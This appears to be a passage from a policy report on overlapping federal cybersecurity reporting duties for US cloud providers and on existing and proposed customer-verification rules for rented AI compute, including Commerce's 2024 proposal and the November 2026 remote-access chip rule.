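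The exit strategies are the weakest part of this reply, because a plan that takes a year to carry out protects a bank from a provider that raises its prices or goes out of business, but not from an outage that lasts an afternoon. The point about existing authority is stronger, at least for banks. After the collapse of Synapse, a company that connected financial apps to banks, some commentators called on regulators to make more use of the Bank Service Company Act. A former Federal Reserve and Treasury official, writing for Open Banker, asked whether the law was still relevant. The law would matter more if the agencies examined the largest providers often and thoroughly, but that takes specialist staff. *The oversight gap* (Ryan, August 2026) described shrinking workforces at all three banking agencies.

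The credit union regulator has no comparable power over outside suppliers, so hiring more examiners would not help credit unions. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has recommended giving adequate powers over these suppliers to both that regulator and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress could do that without creating a new supervisor for the cloud industry, though two more agencies could then examine the same provider.

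## How much do the existing duties duplicate or conflict with one another?

A large cloud provider's federal duties overlap a great deal. Duplication is rarer and occurs mainly in government contracts, and rules seldom conflict so badly that a provider must break one to obey another. The official studies cannot settle the question alone because they count rules without checking how many apply to the same company at once, so a worked example helps.

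### One intrusion at a large provider

Imagine an IaaS provider whose shares trade on a US exchange. One of its services has a Class C FedRAMP certification and already follows the 2026 rules. The company also holds sensitive information under a defense contract, and several banks run payment systems on its machines.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, the company's engineers notice strange commands on some shared machines. By noon they conclude that an intruder broke the isolation between customers, read a civilian agency's files and reached the server that holds the defense information. They rate the incident a 3 on FedRAMP's scale because it disrupts that agency's work. At 2 p.m. the company shuts down the affected machines until at least midnight, which interrupts the banks' payments. On Friday its executives finish estimating how many customers will leave and decide that the incident is material.

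| Who must be told | What starts the clock | Due in this example | Main contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP and the civilian agency | The provider determines that the incident is reportable | Monday, 1 p.m., then regular updates | Whatever the provider knows so far | No |
| Each affected bank | The provider determines that a disruption will probably last four hours or more | As soon as possible after 2 p.m. on Monday | No set form; in practice, which services are down | No |
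| The bank's federal regulator (the bank reports) | The bank determines at 5 p.m. on Monday that the incident is serious | Wednesday, 5 a.m. | Notice that the incident has occurred | No |
| Defense Department | The provider discovers the incident | Thursday, 9 a.m. on a cautious reading | Affected systems and information, attackers' methods | No |
| CISA (not yet in force) | The provider reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred | Thursday, noon | Affected systems, attackers' methods, weaknesses, defenses, effects | No |
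| Investors, through the SEC | The company decides that the incident is material | Thursday of the following week | Nature, scope, timing and effects on the business | Yes |

The provider does not have to report to CISA until the CIRCIA rule takes effect. As Mascellino notes, companies can already report voluntarily, and CISA can keep what they send from the public under its program for protecting critical infrastructure information. The FTC is not in the table because it has no general reporting rule, though a company under an order like GoDaddy's might have to report to the FTC too. State and foreign laws could require further notices.

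### Which reports duplicate each other

The Defense Department's report and the planned CISA report come closest to duplicating each other. The same company would have to send both agencies much of the same technical evidence, with deadlines three hours apart. CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports could remove the need for one of the reports, but only if the two agencies sign an agreement and the Defense Department passes its reports to CISA quickly enough.

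If the server also held controlled unclassified information for a civilian agency, the pending contractor rule that Starks described would require a third report within 72 hours of discovery. The three deadlines would nearly match, but the provider would still have to file three times.

FedRAMP's rules create a smaller duplication, because the provider sends much the same information about an incident to FedRAMP and to every affected agency. This hardly matters with one agency, but notifying many could occupy several employees during the first hour.

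The notices that go to FedRAMP and the banks on Monday afternoon concern different events. FedRAMP's incident rule covers harm to the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, while the bank rule covers lost service. If the provider had removed the intruder without shutting anything down, it would not have had to warn the banks under this rule. A power failure that stopped the machines would have required a warning to the banks but no FedRAMP incident report.

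The SEC filing only partly overlaps with the technical reports, because investors need to know whether customers may leave rather than how the malicious software works.

### Do any of the requirements conflict?

The deadlines in the example run from one hour to ten days after the discovery. The provider can meet all of them, and no rule penalizes it for reporting early, so the deadlines don't conflict, though companies often describe such differences as conflicts.

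The differences do create extra work at a bad time. During that week the provider must decide whether the incident is reportable to FedRAMP and how severe it is, whether it affects sensitive defense information, whether the banks' disruption will last at least four hours, and whether shareholders would consider it important. CIRCIA would also require it to decide whether the incident is "substantial". Each test is worded differently, so the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

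Because the definitions differ, the reporting deadlines also run from slightly different times. The Defense Department's definition covers actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, so a cautious lawyer would count from 9 a.m., when the engineers saw the strange commands. CISA's proposed deadline would run from noon, when the engineers reasonably believed that serious harm had occurred. A company could count both deadlines from the earlier time.

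Record-keeping rules also differ only mildly. The defense clause requires contractors to keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting, while CISA proposed two years for its records. Keeping everything for two years would satisfy both but take more storage.

Keeping the reports consistent is harder. On Monday, the provider might honestly tell FedRAMP that the intruder reached one customer's files. By Thursday it might know of 40 customers, and by the following week it must publish an account that investors can rely on. Changing the account as the facts emerge breaks no rule, but someone has to track what the provider told each agency and correct whatever turns out to be wrong.

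The most serious tension is over public disclosure. A provider's government customers may want an intrusion kept quiet while they check their own systems, but the SEC's rule requires the provider to disclose it in a public filing unless the Attorney General grants a delay.

### What GAO's count of 117 regulations covers

The broadest official count comes from GAO's July 2026 review. GAO searched the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agencies' rules, for ten terms such as "cybersecurity" and "cyber incident reporting". It added rules found through other federal documents and public comments, then read each one to see what it required private companies to send to the government.

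They found 117 regulations in force, from 37 agencies. Of these, 80 required companies to report something on their own initiative, and together they contained 125 reporting requirements:

- 48 on cyber incidents
- 52 on security plans or other technical information
- 25 on reviews, audits or assessments

GAO lists 15 regulations for the information technology sector, but none applies to a company simply because it is a cloud provider. Fourteen are purchasing rules that NASA and the departments of Commerce, Education, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs apply to their own contractors. The other is a labeling program for internet-connected devices. Of the 15, seven require incident reports, eight require plans or technical information, and four require reviews or audits.

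The rules that matter to cloud providers are spread across GAO's other lists, and some are missing:

| Regime | Does it count toward the 117? | Where GAO puts it |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | No | Not listed |
| Civilian agencies' contract clauses | Yes | Information technology |
| Defense Department contract rules and CMMC | Yes | Defense, or defense and technology together |
| CIRCIA | No | Listed as a proposed rule |
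| SEC's 2023 disclosure rule | Yes | All sectors |
| FTC's Section 5 and its orders | No | Not listed, though the FTC's Safeguards Rule is |
| Banking agencies' 36-hour rule | Yes, in three entries | Financial services |

GAO omitted FedRAMP, the most detailed federal regime that many cloud providers face, because it searched the Code of Federal Regulations, and FedRAMP publishes its requirements itself. GAO did not rate duties that come directly from a statute. It also did not count documents that a company must produce only when a regulator asks, which leaves out much of what a bank examiner might request.

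In other places the count overstates duplication and conflict. GAO generally treated each part of the Code as a separate regulation, so the joint 36-hour rule appears once each for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC. The three entries are copies of one harmonized rule, and each bank sends its notice only to its main federal regulator.

GAO also counts two incident-reporting requirements from the Department of Transportation that a contractor would probably experience as one duty. Departments usually put instructions for purchasing staff in one part of the Code and the text of contract clauses in another, and GAO counts a requirement in each of Transportation's parts.

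GAO called the duplication "potential". It looked for regulations that required the same type of report, but did not compare the forms or identify companies subject to both rules. It acknowledged that sorting the regulations took judgment, so another team might not get exactly the same results, and that some entries might be out of date because the government was rewriting its purchasing rules.

GAO's example of repeated paperwork for federal contractors is convincing but limited. Commerce, Education, State, Transportation and Defense all require contractors to document completed security reviews or audits, so a company working for all five could prepare similar evidence five times. The duplication should be smaller for a cloud service with a FedRAMP certification, because agencies are supposed to reuse the existing assessment. GAO did not test whether agencies in practice accept that assessment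 in place of the evidence their contract clauses require. Knowing this would help most in interpreting the technology sector's numbers.

### Two other ways to count duplicates

In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security published an earlier inventory, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, which covered only incident reporting and drew on a council of agencies that Congress had created in CIRCIA. The department counted 45 federal reporting requirements in effect, run by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. GAO's 48 incident requirements came from 27 agencies. The two counts used different methods, so they don't show that only three requirements were added in between.

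More usefully, the inventory compared the rules' requirements and found that they differed in how they defined an incident, what started the reporting period, how long companies had to report, and what the report had to contain. Any of these differences can prevent a company from sending two agencies the same report about the same event.

Under GAO's test, two rules are potentially duplicative if both require any incident report. The field-by-field comparison that CISA proposed in 2024 is much stricter, and CISA named no existing requirement that would pass it.

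The true amount of duplication lies between those results. Measuring it would require collecting the reports that companies filed after actual incidents and checking how much of each report repeated another. No federal agency has published such a study. The Congressional Research Service found the same gap when it compared three Department of Homeland Security rules, from CISA, the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration. It concluded that nobody had a clear account of how many facilities would have to follow all three, as a pipeline company with a port terminal might.

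### What companies say about the burden

GAO has also convened panels of industry representatives and reported their comments in July 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. It promised the panelists confidentiality so that they would speak freely, and most of the comments appear without names.

GAO's first report covers two panels held in May 2025, with 12 participants, each from a different sector. A few, which in that report means two to four, said their staff spent upwards of half their time complying with cyber regulations. A few also said that some organizations spent tens of millions of dollars on compliance. One participant said that up to seven auditors could ask an organization in their sector for the same information. Participants also complained that defense contracts came with different versions of the incident-reporting rules, which affects cloud companies that sell to the military.

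The second panel, in September 2025, had seven participants. According to GAO, one said their sector already had to report incidents to its regulator within an hour and would also have to report to CISA within 72 hours. The burden comes from preparing a second report with different contents while the same people are trying to stop the attack. The deadlines themselves are less of a problem, because a company that can file within an hour can also file within three days. Several participants said more generally that reporting takes time away from responding to an attack.

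The most recent panel met in July 2026, with two representatives each from energy, finance and health care. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) reported that participants identified conflicting and redundant rules that made their jobs much harder. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of the panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives a financial example in which some participants described reporting one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under its proposed rule, and through the SEC within four business days.

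That example makes the deadlines look more comparable than they are. The SEC's four days start only when a company decides that an incident is material, and CISA's 24 hours start only when it pays a ransom. A chart that lists these deadlines without their starting points can make a sequence of reports look like a conflict.

An energy participant on the same panel gave one possible example of a more serious conflict. According to Ampyx Cyber, the participant said that rules on safeguarding sensitive information about the power grid clashed with rules requiring companies to send incident details to regulators. Extra staff would not solve the problem if a company could not lawfully send what another rule required. But GAO did not elaborate, so it is unclear whether the company was unable to comply or just needed a secure way to send the information.

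The panels provide little evidence about cloud providers specifically. Only one of the 25 seats across the three reports went to one of the largest providers, Google, in September 2025. A policy and security nonprofit represented the technology sector on the first panels, and the sector had no representative on the last. GAO chose participants from organizations that had filed comments on CIRCIA or on harmonization. It picked the first two groups at random from that pool, but companies that found the rules tolerable had less reason to comment and so were less likely to be selected. The groups also aren't fully independent, because the Electric Power Supply Association took part in both 2025 and 2026.

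The other frequently cited evidence comes from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates efforts to make cyber rules consistent. In 2023 it asked the public where the rules overlapped. ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses from 11 critical infrastructure sectors and from trade associations, nonprofits and researchers. The respondents, many of them associations, represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organizations. The summary reports their views, which ONCD did not adopt as its own.

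The best-known figure comes from the financial industry's coordinating council, which told ONCD that many security chiefs in the sector spent 30 to more than 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance. A few of GAO's participants gave a similar figure two years later, but they were describing staff at a handful of organizations rather than security chiefs in finance.

Both figures also measure all compliance work, including work that a single well-designed rule would still require. If a security chief spends 40 percent of the week on compliance, and a quarter of that repeats work done for another regulator, ending the repetition would free 10 percent of the week. Neither ONCD nor GAO estimates how much of the work is repetition. Some of the repetition may come from state and foreign rules, which ONCD's respondents also complained about. Federal agencies could not fix that part by agreeing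 among themselves.

Neither source estimates how much duplication costs cloud providers. The cost probably varies widely, because a large provider with hundreds of government contracts could have many overlapping reports to file, while a startup that rents chips to private companies might have almost none.

The time estimates may already be out of date, because companies can now give much of the drafting and form-filling to AI. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argued in November that AI-driven compliance makes it less important than ever to fix inefficient cyber rules. This is plausible for security plans, which often present the same facts in a different format, but less persuasive for the first hours of an incident, when the hardest part is finding out what happened. Executives are also still responsible for deciding whether an incident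 is material, even if software prepares the analysis.

### The case for separate reports

Several reports on one incident can be justified because the recipients need to act at different times. In the example, the civilian agency needs to know on Monday so it can change passwords and protect its other systems. The banks need to switch to backup arrangements. CISA wants enough technical detail to warn other possible victims, and the Defense Department needs to work out what an adversary may have learned. Investors can wait until the company understands the effect on its business.

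A single incident report would not work well for the agency, the banks and investors. If it were due within an hour, the company could not yet say much about the financial effects or the attackers' methods. If it were due only after the company had decided whether the incident was material, it would reach the agency and the banks too late to serve as a warning. And if it contained the full technical details, releasing it to investors would also give attackers information they could use to exploit the same weakness.

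In its 2025 rule for ships and ports, the Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's proposed definition of a substantial incident. It requires operators to report without delay to the National Response Center instead of to CISA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Coast Guard described the two systems as complementary but said they had distinct operational purposes. A cyberattack that disables cargo equipment may endanger people nearby, so the Coast Guard has reason to want a call before a detailed form.

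Overlapping rules may also improve security. A few participants in GAO's first panels said executives had been reluctant to invest in cybersecurity before federal rules required it. This is modest evidence, but the participants have an interest in lighter regulation, so their remark is more credible than the same remark from a regulator.

These arguments justify different deadlines and recipients, but they do much less to justify different forms and definitions for the same facts. Participants in the first panels said that companies often sent agencies the same information in different formats, which the agencies' purposes don't seem to require. For example, CISA and the Defense Department could use the same list of affected systems.

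The argument that overlapping rules serve different purposes is weakest for routine security plans and audits, because no attack is under way and the agencies are all checking nearly the same thing, whether the contractor's security is good enough. An agency with unusually sensitive data may need an additional test. But if the State and Transportation departments buy the same service for similar data, the government would learn little from a second full review.

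## What customer verification duties exist or have been proposed for compute?

No federal rule in force requires US cloud providers to verify all their foreign customers. Sanctions law, export controls and a 2025 rule on sensitive data require narrower checks. Since November 19, 2026, operators of some overseas data centers have also had to find out where their largest customers' parent companies are based. The Commerce Department proposed a general verification requirement in January 2024 but has not finalized it.

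### Checks that already apply

Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the sanctions lists. The ban on doing business with listed parties also covers any company in which they together own at least half, even if the company itself is not listed. Other sanctions ban most business with entire countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Cloud providers therefore check customers' names against the lists and try to block sign-ups from those countries.

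These rules set no procedure for verifying identity, but a company can owe a civil penalty for serving a listed customer even if it did not know who the customer was. In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC nearly $3 million over software and services that reached sanctioned customers, mostly Russian ones. Microsoft sold through resellers and often lacked complete information about the end customers. Its screening also missed some companies owned by listed parties and some names in Cyrillic.

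Export controls require a different check. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licenses to send advanced chips and certain software to particular countries, users or uses, so exporters have to know who will receive them. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* says compliance staff who know these rules and the sanctions programs would recognize much of the language in Commerce's 2024 proposal.

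For years, these controls applied to shipping a chip but not to renting it out. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country. Some military uses were an exception, because BIS restricts what Americans may do to support foreign weapons programs and military intelligence. In May 2025 it warned that renting out chips to train AI models for such purposes could require a license, depending on what the provider knows about the customer's purpose.

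The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025. It prohibits or restricts deals that would give six countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health or location records, or to certain data related to the government. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

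For cloud services, the Justice Department's rule mostly requires the customer to check the provider, which is the reverse of customer verification. An American hospital chain that wants to store patient records with a Chinese-owned cloud company must find out who owns that company, and can go ahead only under CISA's security requirements. A US provider that holds such data itself must make similar checks on its own suppliers, staff and investors. But if a Chinese company rents an American server and brings its own data, the rule generally doesn't restrict the rental, because no American's data changes hands.

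### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers briefly, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. If the hackers rented through a foreign reseller that kept no record of their identity, a legal demand for records might turn up nothing useful.

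Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21. Commenters said that providers had no standard set of questions for new customers but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on AI, also directed Commerce to make providers ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers too, and to require reports when a foreign person used American cloud services to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

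The Bureau of Industry and Security's later proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the two orders. It would cover any US person that offers IaaS, including American resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. It defines IaaS broadly enough to include free trials, rented physical machines, and services that speed up websites by storing copies around the world. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that this definition had no coherent scope.

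### How the customer identification program would work

Each provider would write its own customer identification program, suited to its size, products and risks, within minimum requirements. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the draft text. For a new account, the provider would go through these steps:

1. Find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the remaining steps do not apply.
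2. Collect each foreign customer's or owner's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details, the places from which they will use the service, and the network addresses from which they manage the account.
3. Verify their identities before opening the account, through documents, other methods such as database checks, or both.
4. Follow a written procedure if verification fails. The provider might refuse the account, restrict and monitor it while trying again, or close it.
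5. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or someone last uses it, and recheck the information periodically.

The provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Commerce left out national identification numbers because commenters had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. The provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be American. To find out who was foreign, it would in practice have to question everyone who signed up.

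A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a customer, or exercises "substantial control" over it. The definition is meant to stop a foreign hacker from setting up a Delaware company and renting servers in its name. It would work less well for a US subsidiary of a large foreign company. The subsidiary counts as a US person because it is organized under American law, and if no individual owns 25 percent of the parent, the subsidiary's only beneficial owners are the individuals with "substantial control". Commerce asked for comments on what that phrase should mean.

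Another gap is that the definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality. A foreign agent who signs up from an apartment in Chicago would therefore count as a US person.

### Resellers, certifications and exemptions

American resellers would have the same duties as other providers, though they could adopt the program of the company whose services they resell. A provider would have to make sure that each foreign reseller had its own program. A provider that learned a reseller had not fixed a problem would have 30 days to end the relationship. Commerce could ask for any provider's or reseller's written program and expect it within ten days.

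Every year, the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its program. The certification would include the number of IaaS customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts the provider had been unable to verify, with a plan for each. Providers would keep customers' identity records, mainly so that investigators could obtain them through legal process, and would not routinely send them to Commerce.

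Commerce could exempt a provider that ran an approved program to deter abuse. Under such a program, the provider would look for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. In deciding, Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and worked with other companies to detect abuse. It would also consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and could revoke an exemption at any time. One advantage of this alternative is that monitoring accounts might expose a hacker whose false passport passed an identity check. However, many customers would object more to being monitored than to showing identification.

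The proposal would also let Commerce impose "special measures" that prohibit or limit accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a country with many abusers of US cloud services. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Without such measures, a verified foreign customer, including a Chinese AI developer, could rent as much computing power as it could afford.

### Reports on foreign AI training

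The part of the proposal that came from the AI order would require a provider to report to Commerce within 15 days if it knew of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look at its usage data. Providers exempt from the customer identification program would still have to file these reports.

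A report would identify the foreign person and give the planned dates of the training run, the type of chips and the estimated number of computing operations. It would also describe how the developer protects the finished model from theft and disclose any breaches in the previous four years. A foreign reseller would report to its US provider, which would pass the report on.

Commerce left the definition of a large model to technical conditions that it planned to publish separately and update as the technology changed. The executive order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum size for the computing cluster.

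The duty could apply even to investments. In the draft's example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model.

### What the revocation of the AI order changed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2025) that March recorded the revocation but still listed Executive Order 13984, from 2021, among the measures taken under the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The 2021 order therefore still supports the proposed verification of foreign customers, but the order that called for the reports on AI training is no longer in force.

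The proposed rules for foreign resellers may still have a legal basis. The explicit instruction to cover foreign resellers came from the revoked order, but the 2021 order mentions foreign persons who are "sub-lessees" of American cloud services. Commerce could argue that this lets it require checks on a reseller's customers. In March 2025, AGORA listed the whole proposal as not yet final.

### Commerce's cost estimate

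Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the proposal would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 companies and the high one on 1,837, including many resellers. At the high end, the average is about $93,000 per company.

Some of Commerce's cost assumptions look too low for the largest providers. Commerce allowed about 20 minutes, or $39, to check each new account, and assumed at most 1,000 such accounts per company each year. A provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts would spend $3.9 million on these checks alone, though it would probably automate much of the work. The estimate also leaves out the sales that some commenters predicted providers would lose to foreign competitors that ask fewer questions. Commerce could not put a dollar value on the attacks that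 verification might prevent, so the figures cannot show whether the proposal would be worth its cost.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly closed the rental loophole with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. An interim final rule is binding at once, but the agency may revise it after public comment. Comments are due 60 days after publication, in practice by January 19, 2027. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on buying chips, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The press release attributes the drafting to Treasury and the National Security Council.

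The rule requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the party responsible knows that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products on a shopping site.

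"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is far more chips than most startups rent but far fewer than are used to train leading AI models. BIS counts data centers together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate equipment.

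The rule requires data center operators to investigate whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers, so confirming that a customer has a Singapore address is not enough if its parent company is in Shenzhen. Operators also have to keep checking, because if a data center received its chips lawfully and later begins to supply significant computing power to a Chinese-owned company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a license. Chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers too, so a data center may have to answer its supplier's questions about its own clients.

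Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they risk future export restrictions. The deadline is for obtaining the license, not applying for it, so compliance depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US do not need these licenses if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud provider could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a local rival, but it would still have to watch for large customers with Chinese parent companies.

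The November rule covers far fewer customers than the 2024 proposal but restricts them much more heavily. A provider does not have to verify an individual who rents one server for an afternoon. For a large customer, however, it must find out where the ultimate parent is based, because that can determine whether the rental is lawful.

### Are data centers inside the United States covered?

The rule probably does not cover data centers in the United States, even though it refers to data centers "wherever located". The license requirement applies only when someone exports or reexports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. Delivering chips from a US warehouse to a data center in Virginia is none of these. BIS's summary of the rule also refers to overseas data centers, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the agency's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning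 it. BIS could remove the doubt by stating in the final version that US data centers are excluded.

Suppose a Singapore startup with a parent company in Shenzhen wants to rent 1,000 H200 chips from an American provider. The order comes to nearly 16 million TPP, so the provider needs a license if the chips are in Malaysia. If they are in Oregon, the November rule probably does not apply. The provider must still make sure it is not serving a sanctioned company or knowingly supporting a foreign military program, but it does not need BIS's permission merely because the parent is Chinese.

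The 2024 proposal would apply to the Oregon rental. The provider would have to verify the startup and its beneficial owners, and could then rent it the chips. If Commerce had also kept the requirement to report AI training, it might learn what the chips were for.

### The verification condition on chip exports to China

Another Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), includes a customer verification condition for chips exported to China. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify for this review, an exporter must show, among other things, that the buyer has "rigorous" procedures for verifying its own customers and preventing unauthorized remote access.

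The exporter must describe those procedures to BIS and list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or with parent companies there. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees.

The condition therefore depends on checks by private companies. A Chinese cloud company screens its customers, the American exporter collects the results, and BIS reviews them. The exporter has a strong interest in completing the sale and few ways to check what happens in a data center in China. BIS reserves the right to confirm the exporter's certifications, but how well it can do so will depend on how much access it gets.

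### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind BIS's powers, so that BIS could control remote access to restricted technology as well as its physical export. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It would give BIS stronger legal authority to regulate chip rentals, even when the chips never leave the United States. BIS would still have to write the rules on what providers must ask their customers.

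The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would permit providers to report voluntarily to Commerce. This would burden them much less than the 2024 proposal but also produce less information, because a provider can report only what it already knows about its customers, and a careless one may know very little.

| Measure | Whose identity or ownership matters | Who checks | Who receives information | Status |
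|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC sanctions | All customers and their owners | Any US company | OFAC, when a company blocks property or rejects a transaction | Binding |
| Justice Department data rule | Foreign-linked parties that could reach bulk sensitive data, including cloud suppliers | US companies that hold the data | Justice Department, in certain cases | Binding |
| January 2026 chip-export rule | Remote users of chips sent to China or Macau | The buyer, with the exporter collecting the results | BIS, in the license application | Binding as a condition of case-by-case review |
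| November 2026 rule | Large users of overseas data centers, and their ultimate parents | Data center operators and chip exporters | BIS, mainly through license applications | Binding, and open for comment until January 19, 2027 |
| 2024 proposal: customer identification | Foreign IaaS customers and foreign beneficial owners | US providers and their resellers | Commerce, through annual certifications | Proposed |
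| 2024 proposal: AI training reports | Foreign persons training large AI models | US providers and their foreign resellers | Commerce, usually within 15 days | Proposed, under an order since revoked |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of restricted technology, as BIS would specify | As BIS would specify | BIS | Bill that the House has passed |
| Cloud Security Act | No general verification duty | Providers that choose to report | Commerce | Bill |

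## Would a customer verification regime make the fragmentation worse?

Customer verification would give cloud providers one more federal program, so by a simple count it would make the fragmentation worse. But it would repeat little of what FedRAMP, CISA, the SEC, the FTC and the bank regulators require, because none of them collects information about who rents a provider's machines. Most of the duplication would be with sanctions and export controls, which already make providers find out who owns some of their customers.

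### Comparing verification with the existing rules

The table sets Commerce's 2024 proposal beside the rules that already apply or soon will.

| Regime | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | What the provider collects or writes | Who receives it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 verification proposal | US IaaS providers and their resellers | A new account, then periodic review | Identities of foreign customers and owners | Commerce gets a yearly certification; investigators can demand the records | Commerce |
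| FedRAMP | Services that federal agencies use | An application, a major change, an incident | Evidence of security | FedRAMP and agency customers | Recognized assessors |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Larger organizations in 16 sectors, and some smaller ones | A substantial incident or a ransom payment | A technical account of the attack | CISA | CISA |
| SEC disclosure | Companies that file public reports | A material incident; the annual report | Effects on the business; how it manages cyber risk | Investors | SEC |
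| FTC data security | Most businesses | An investigation or an existing order | Proof that security is reasonable and promises are true | FTC | FTC, and an outside assessor under some orders |
| Bank rules | Companies that perform certain services for banks | A disruption of four hours or more; an examination | A warning to banks; answers to examiners | Banks and their regulators | Banking agencies |
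| Sanctions | All US companies | Any dealing with a customer | Enough to screen customers and their owners | OFAC, if the company blocks property or rejects a transaction | OFAC |
| November 2026 chip rule | Overseas data centers and chip exporters | Large-scale use by a company with a parent in China or certain other countries | The location of the ultimate parent | BIS, in a license application | BIS |

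A provider could not use its CISA reports or SEC filings to identify a customer, and its customer files would not help it write those reports or filings. The certification form comes closest to duplicating the security rules, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would have each provider use it to describe the tools it has for detecting malicious activity. A provider with a FedRAMP certification has probably already described much of its monitoring to FedRAMP.

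The overlap with sanctions is larger. To screen a foreign customer properly, a provider needs to know the customer's name, country and something about who owns it. Commerce believed that many providers already collected the basic information its proposal would require. If so, a provider could use one customer file for both purposes and ask the customer one set of questions. The filings would still differ, because providers report a customer to OFAC only when something is wrong, while every provider would have to report to Commerce each year.

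Commerce would be a new regulator for some providers but not others. A company that runs data centers in Asia already has to follow BIS export rules for its chips. A small web host in Ohio that has never exported anything would be dealing with BIS for the first time.

### A shell company rents servers through a reseller

In one hypothetical case, a shell company in Cyprus rents 20 ordinary servers in Oregon from a reseller in Singapore, which buys its capacity from a large US provider. A Cypriot lawyer owns the company on paper, but a Russian firm on OFAC's sanctions list controls it and uses the servers to break into an American utility. The table shows what the US provider would have to do.

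| Regime | When the shell company signs up | When the provider learns who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Nothing | Nothing |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Nothing | Nothing; the utility reports the break-in |
| SEC disclosure | Nothing | Nothing, unless the episode is material to the provider's investors |
| FTC data security | Nothing | Nothing, unless the provider made false claims about screening its customers |
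| Bank rules | Nothing | Nothing |
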